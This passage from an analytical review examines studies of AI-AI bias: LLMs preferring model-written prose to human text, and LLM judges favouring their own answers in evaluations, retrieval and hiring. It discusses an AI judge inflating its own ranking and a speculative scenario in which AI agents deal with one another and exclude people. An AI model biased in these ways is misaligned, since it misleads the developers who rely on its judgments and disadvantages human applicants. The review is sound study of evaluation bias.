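They attribute this to LLMs being lenient toward weak papers, which are more common among LLM-assisted papers. Suppose an LLM gives every paper 6.5, while people give weak papers 3 and strong ones 6. The LLM then rates weak papers 3.5 points higher than people do, and strong ones 0.5 points higher. If 60% of LLM-assisted papers and 30% of human papers are weak, the LLM's ratings are on average 2.3 points higher than people's for the first group and 1.4 points higher for the second. The LLM would appear to favor LLM-assisted papers by 0.9 points, even though authorship had no effect on its ratings. Actual LLM ratings can be nearly this uniform. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete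 reviews, nearly all its ratings fell between 6 and 7.

The question is not quite settled, since one of their analyses still found extra leniency toward LLM-assisted papers of middling quality. But the same problem can affect any study that compares different items by different authors. Laurito and colleagues avoid it by comparing texts about the same item. A model could also prefer one of two equivalent abstracts and yet rate whole papers without that bias, because prose is a small part of what a reviewer assesses.

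### Why a model might prefer model prose

Laurito and colleagues suggest a *halo effect*, in which a good impression of the prose improves the judgment of the product. The halo effect describes the error but doesn't explain why model prose makes a good impression.

Yu doubts that the selectors respond to the author's identity, because nobody tells them who wrote each text. The bias may be "style-based overfitting", a reaction to surface patterns that current models happen to favor. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this is possible but reply that it is still bad reasoning and harms people just as much. Evidence from labels supports Yu's explanation. In Haverals and Martin's study, labels naming an AI as the author made models less likely to choose GPT-4's passages, whereas a preference for AI authors should have made them more likely to do so. The distinction matters in practice because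 a person can copy a style.

The selectors may also be reacting against something in the human texts. People's writing sometimes contains dialect, unusual grammar or other signs of class, race or nationality, which model prose mostly lacks. Laurito and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI made racist decisions based on dialect. The apparent bias against humans could therefore be prejudice against particular groups of people, and Laurito and colleagues think this probably explains part of the effect. The gap is indeed smaller for abstracts and encyclopedia summaries, which tend to be in standard English, but these may also be better written than the ads. Correcting only the grammar and spelling of the human ads would help to distinguish such prejudice from a preference for better writing.

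The remaining possible explanation is familiarity, usually measured as low perplexity. Much of the research on it concerns search engines rather than chatbots. A *dense retriever* is a small language model that turns a query and each document into lists of numbers, then ranks the documents by how closely their numbers match the query's. Several popular retrievers rank a language model's rewrite of a passage above the human original, even though both have the same meaning.

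In *PERPLEXITY-TRAP*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute this to perplexity. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and the retriever gave that text higher relevance scores. They propose that this happens because learning to predict words and learning to match documents push a model's parameters in similar directions.

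They then estimated the causal effect with a two-stage regression that uses authorship to predict perplexity and the predicted perplexity to explain the score. The effect had the expected direction in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and was significant in ten. But with only two kinds of author, this calculation comes down to

effect = (model text's score − human text's score) / (model text's perplexity − human text's perplexity).

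It therefore assumes that authorship affects the score only through perplexity. If retrievers preferred model text for its vocabulary or structure, the formula would still attribute the preference to perplexity. The temperature experiment is better evidence, because a model wrote all the versions.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, found that the preference depends on training and can favor either human or LLM-written text. They trained a retriever called Contriever further on different texts, then tested it on a collection of human passages and Llama 2 rewrites. The table shows how often the human and Llama 2 versions of the right passage came first.

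| Contriever's fine-tuning | Human version first | Model version first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO, a standard search dataset | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2 rewrites of those passages | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Other results fit this pattern less well. On a second collection, fine-tuning on human text shifted Contriever's preference toward the model's versions, and one other retriever still preferred human text after training on the rewrites. Xion and Nejdl also checked how often each retriever gave the higher score to the passage with lower perplexity for that retriever. This happened about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42% of the time in one case. The result counts against perplexity as the explanation, but the measurement may be unreliable, because they had to attach a word-prediction component to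 a retriever that later training had changed.

These results don't rule out a broader effect of familiarity, in which a system may come to prefer the style of the text it was trained to treat as a good answer. If chatbots resemble retrievers in this respect, training them on more model-written text could strengthen AI–AI bias, and training them on different text could weaken it. Nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on the selectors.

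### The gate tax and exclusion

Laurito and colleagues fear two consequences. In the more conservative scenario, AI systems remain assistants, and companies and institutions use them to sift large numbers of applications, offers and proposals. People who don't use a good model to polish their text would lose out. The price of access to such a model would become a "gate tax" on taking part, falling hardest on people without the money or the know-how.

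This conclusion depends on assistants having substantial influence over the decision. In peer review, GPT-4o's own reviews were far more lenient than those of people who used an LLM, which suggests that human involvement can dilute a model's tendencies. The conclusion also depends on a bias seen in tie-breaks still mattering when the candidates differ in substance, and on the necessary writing help being expensive. The last assumption has some support in the original data, where GPT-4's text had a larger advantage than GPT-3.5's. If a free model later writes equally persuasive text, the tax shrinks to the effort of using it. Yu asks whether the remedy should be to correct the bias or to give everyone access to AI help. Universal access would remove the disadvantage, but people would still have to run their words through a model to be judged fairly.

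In the other scenario, which Laurito and colleagues call speculative, the traders are AI agents acting on their own account, or companies built closely around private models. The agents prefer offers written by language models, so they deal more and more with one another. People lose contracts, and then the capital and connections that come with them. Eventually, even an unbiased agent has reason to avoid people because of their weaker position.

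This would happen only if ordinary people had no access to the best writing models, since they could otherwise have a model write their offers. The preference would also have to outweigh price and reputation, and the agents in Allouah and colleagues' shop did respond to prices, ratings and reviews. Finally, the preference would have to last. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge Gary Becker's argument that perfect competition erodes the effects of discrimination because biased buyers forgo good deals, but they point to later models in which discrimination persists in imperfect markets. Software updates add another uncertainty. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent's purchases shifted substantially between products and its preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top.

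## Preference for a model's own output

Developers use LLM judges both to compare models and to train them. A judge biased toward its own prose would raise its own ranking in those comparisons.

### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models favor their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarize 2,000 news articles that already had human-written summaries. They then showed each model two summaries of the same article, one of them its own, and asked it which was better or, in a separate test, which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its own summaries only from the human-written ones.

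Nobody graded the summaries, so a model that preferred its own might have been right. The study's main evidence of bias comes from adding together how often each model chose its own summary over the other's. Suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. These add up to 130%, so both models preferred their own summary on at least 30% of the articles, and they can't both be right. The study's actual totals also exceeded 100%. But two models with different tastes, each writing what it likes, would produce the same result even if neither recognized its own writing.

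Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. After training on 500 articles, both were over 90% accurate, and across the trained models self-preference rose in line with self-recognition. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship, which the researchers took as evidence that it was not a side effect of training. But training also made the models more confident in their choices. Greater confidence moves both scores further from 50%, so they could rise together without one causing the other.

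Swapping the author labels tests the idea more directly. On one of the two news collections, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to whichever summary carried their own label. There was no clear difference on the other collection, or for Llama 2. Żatuchin also cites two later studies that found no consistent self-recognition.

Wataoka and colleagues explain self-preference by familiarity, which doesn't require a model to recognize its own text. They compared how six open models and people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers. Four of the models favored the answer with lower perplexity more strongly than people did, and at a given perplexity they judged their own answers much like other answers. However, one of these four slightly underrated its own answers overall, which familiarity alone does not explain. The researchers also could not obtain perplexities from GPT-4, the model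 with the strongest self-preference.

GPT-4's bias score was 0.520, because it agreed with people in 94.5% of the cases where they preferred its answer but in only 42.5% of the cases where they preferred the other one. Human error may explain much of this gap. Suppose GPT-4's answer really is better in 900 of 1,000 pairs, and people choose wrongly 10% of the time. They will prefer the other answer in 180 pairs, wrongly in 90 of them. An unbiased judge that always picked the better answer would agree with people in 90 of these 180 pairs and in 810 of the other 820, and would still score 0.49. These assumptions are realistic, since people actually preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs that had a winner. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites agreement of 81–82% between human judges of chatbot answers, which is about what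 two people with a 10% error rate would reach.

### How much survives better controls

Tasks with an answer key avoid the problem of human error. Chen and colleagues tested 11 judges against the same seven opponents and found that the models best at solving the problems were also the best judges and chose their own answers most often. Most of these choices were correct. On math problems where only one answer was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer.

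Yet when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was wrong, the model preferred it 86% of the time. The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 90 of 100 such pairs and wrong in the other ten. If it chooses its own answer in 88 of the 90 and eight of the ten, then 92% of those choices are correct, but it also prefers its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

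A judge may back its own mistake simply because it finds the problem hard and would accept anyone's wrong answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and keeping the opposing answer the same. Self-preference is then

probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer.

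They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the new baseline, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, had given its own wrong math answers a 28% chance of winning, but gave other models' wrong answers a slightly higher chance.

Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, seven of 11 models still favored their own answers, Llama 3.3 70B by 23 percentage points. This does not seem to come from judges repeating their own mistakes, because the results were similar when the replacement gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Chen and colleagues had found that judges favor their own mistakes less if they reason step by step before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found this remedy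 unreliable with the new baseline, and some Qwen models became more biased.

The control also reversed the result for the news summaries from Panickssery and colleagues. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary. This reversal is less certain than the math results because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. Inferior summaries can also differ greatly in quality, unlike wrong answers to math problems, so the judge may have been right to prefer the replacements to its own summaries.

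Yang and colleagues tried to remove differences in quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equal answers in both orders. A model's self-preference score was how often it chose its own answer both times, minus how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest score (0.741 − 0.434 = 0.307) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest (0.193 − 0.422 = −0.229).

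The subtraction removes general preferences for a style only in part, though Yang and colleagues argue that it removes them, because the baseline is an average over many other models' answers. If LongCat writes in a style that every judge likes, then LongCat, like the other judges, will rate its answers above the average answer, and this will raise its self-preference score. Claude's negative score could likewise mean that judges in general find its answers less appealing. Settling this would require checking how other judges rate the same answers.

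Style seems to explain part of self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* found that both the style of the answers and the judge's later training influence it. Rewriting both answers in a single style reduced self-preference by a third to a half, according to Żatuchin's summary of that study.

### The effect of a bare label

Chae and colleagues' experiment with sets of story elements also included a round without labels, in which ten models scored 300 sets on a seven-point scale. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. In the raw scores, Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, and a small Qwen model rated its own 0.90 points lower, but nearly every judge gave Kimi's sets high marks.

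Chae and colleagues treat this as evidence against familiarity as the explanation, since each model made characteristic choices and its own sets should have been the most familiar to it. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models chose the sentences but did not write them, and the sets did not necessarily have low perplexity for the model that chose them.

Labeling sets as "your own selection" or "another language model" brought back a bias, which differed between models. Compared with the unlabeled round, Claude Opus 4.7 rated sets labeled as its own 0.28 points higher and barely changed its ratings under the other label. GPT-5.5 barely changed its ratings of sets labeled as its own, but rated those labeled as another model's 0.34 points lower. Familiarity can't explain these shifts, because the text stayed the same.

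In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised ratings for novelty by 0.24 and for excitement by 0.21 on a ten-point scale, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These shifts are small, and most LLM judges get no author label. The effect matters more when a model revises its own draft or grades records of its own behavior. Anthropic included a self-preference evaluation among the alignment tests in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

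### The own-model premium

The data behind the *PNAS* study can separate a shared taste from self-preference, because the same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them and the human versions. This gives a five-by-five table for each type of item, with a model judging its own text in five of the 25 cells. Żatuchin rebuilt the tables from the public data, 21,828 valid choices in all, and fitted the model

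y = overall average + generator effect + selector effect + own-model premium + error.

Here y is the share of choices that went to the model-written text. The generator effect measures how often selectors in general choose a given model's text, and the selector effect measures how often a given selector chooses model-written text in general. The premium applies only when generator and selector are the same model. Because the table is complete, the estimated premium is the average of the five own-text cells minus the average of the other 20. For products this is 0.788 − 0.775 = 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points.

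| Items | Share choosing own model's text | Share choosing another model's text | Own-model premium | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Papers | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | | | +0.019 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

To test whether the combined premium could be due to chance, Żatuchin reassigned the selectors' names in all 120 possible ways and recalculated the premium each time. In 17 of the 120 versions, it was at least as large as the actual premium. The test had a 97% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05, so a premium of that size is unlikely, but the test could easily miss one of 0.02. The film result is the least certain, because the test had only a 42% chance of detecting a premium of 0.05 on films alone, and in one film cell the share changed from 54%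 to 70% between runs of the same test.

Among the product-description comparisons that Llama 3.1 70B decided by content, it favored its own text by 1.9 points. Across all comparisons, it chose its own descriptions 19.5 points less often than it chose other models'. That gap can be misleading because the order of the options decided 72% of the comparisons that involved its own text, compared with 26% of the rest.

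Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and declares this as a competing interest. Shared preferences among models would matter to that business, because one text could then suit all of them. However, anyone can recalculate the results from the public data.

In these data, the preference for model-written text is almost entirely shared across models. All five selectors favored GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones, choosing them in 77% to 95% of cases. The lack of a clear preference for a model's own text is also some evidence against perplexity as the main cause of AI–AI bias. A model's own text should be the most familiar to it, so if familiarity strongly affected its choices, it should have clearly favored its own text over other models' text.

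The reanalysis covers only five models from 2023 and 2024, and results can differ on other tasks. Żatuchin applied the same formula to a study in which four models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved and one written by a model, and found a premium of 0.148. But a passage that a model writes to answer a question also contains the answer that model would give without any passage, so it may favor the passage for its content rather than its style.

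Models may also favor other models from the same family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tested judges that never scored their own output. They favored models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, according to Żatuchin's summary. In the *PNAS* data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no such preference for each other's text, but a single pair of models is too little evidence to rule out a family preference.

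### Self-preference in hiring

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports much larger effects in resume screening. The study used 2,245 resumes that people wrote before language models were widely used. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary for every resume, based on the rest of it. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one and chose the stronger. After adjustment for length, tone and other features of the text, the five larger models with the strongest effects had a self-preference of 67% to 82%. This figure is the difference between two selection rates, so 82% means the model chose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The smallest model showed no such preference.

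These comparisons were all with human text, so they may show only a general preference for model-written text. Xu and colleagues also had three of the models compare their own summaries with each other's, and the raw results look quite different.

| Summaries compared | Preference of the first model | Preference of the second model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3's, by 28 points | DeepSeek-V3's, by 39 points |
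| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-V3's, by 69 points | DeepSeek-V3's, by 6.7 points |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o's, by 45 points | Llama's, by 1.6 points |

In two of the three pairings, both models preferred the same summaries, and in the third, Llama was almost indifferent. After adjustment for features of the text, DeepSeek-V3 still favored its own text by 12 to 15.5 points, while GPT-4o and Llama did not consistently favor theirs. With human annotators' verdicts as the measure of quality, none of the three had a statistically significant preference for its own text over another model's.

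The hiring study and the reanalysis are therefore compatible. Both found that models strongly prefer model-written text to human text, and neither found that models generally prefer their own text to that of other models. DeepSeek-V3, which was not in the *PNAS* study, may be an exception. An applicant would probably gain most of the advantage by using any capable model, even if the employer uses a different one.

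Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. In each round, the evaluator chose four candidates to interview from five human-written resumes and five versions with its own summary. The versions with its summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. The simulation did not include resumes by other models, so it measures the disadvantage of not using AI, and not the benefit of using the same AI as the employer.

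Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text, which reduced the gap from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o, from 79% to 30% for Llama and from 72% to 60% for DeepSeek-V3. They designed it to disrupt self-recognition, but it mentions only people and AI, so it would work equally well against a general preference for AI prose.

The other remedy added two small models with little bias and took a majority vote, which reduced the gaps to between 23% and 30%. Much of this reduction would occur even if the small models voted at random. The large model's verdict would then stand three times in four, and its gap would halve, from 82% to 41% in GPT-4o's case. Random votes would also halve a justified preference for a better applicant, so an employer would need to check that the majority vote still picks the strongest candidates.
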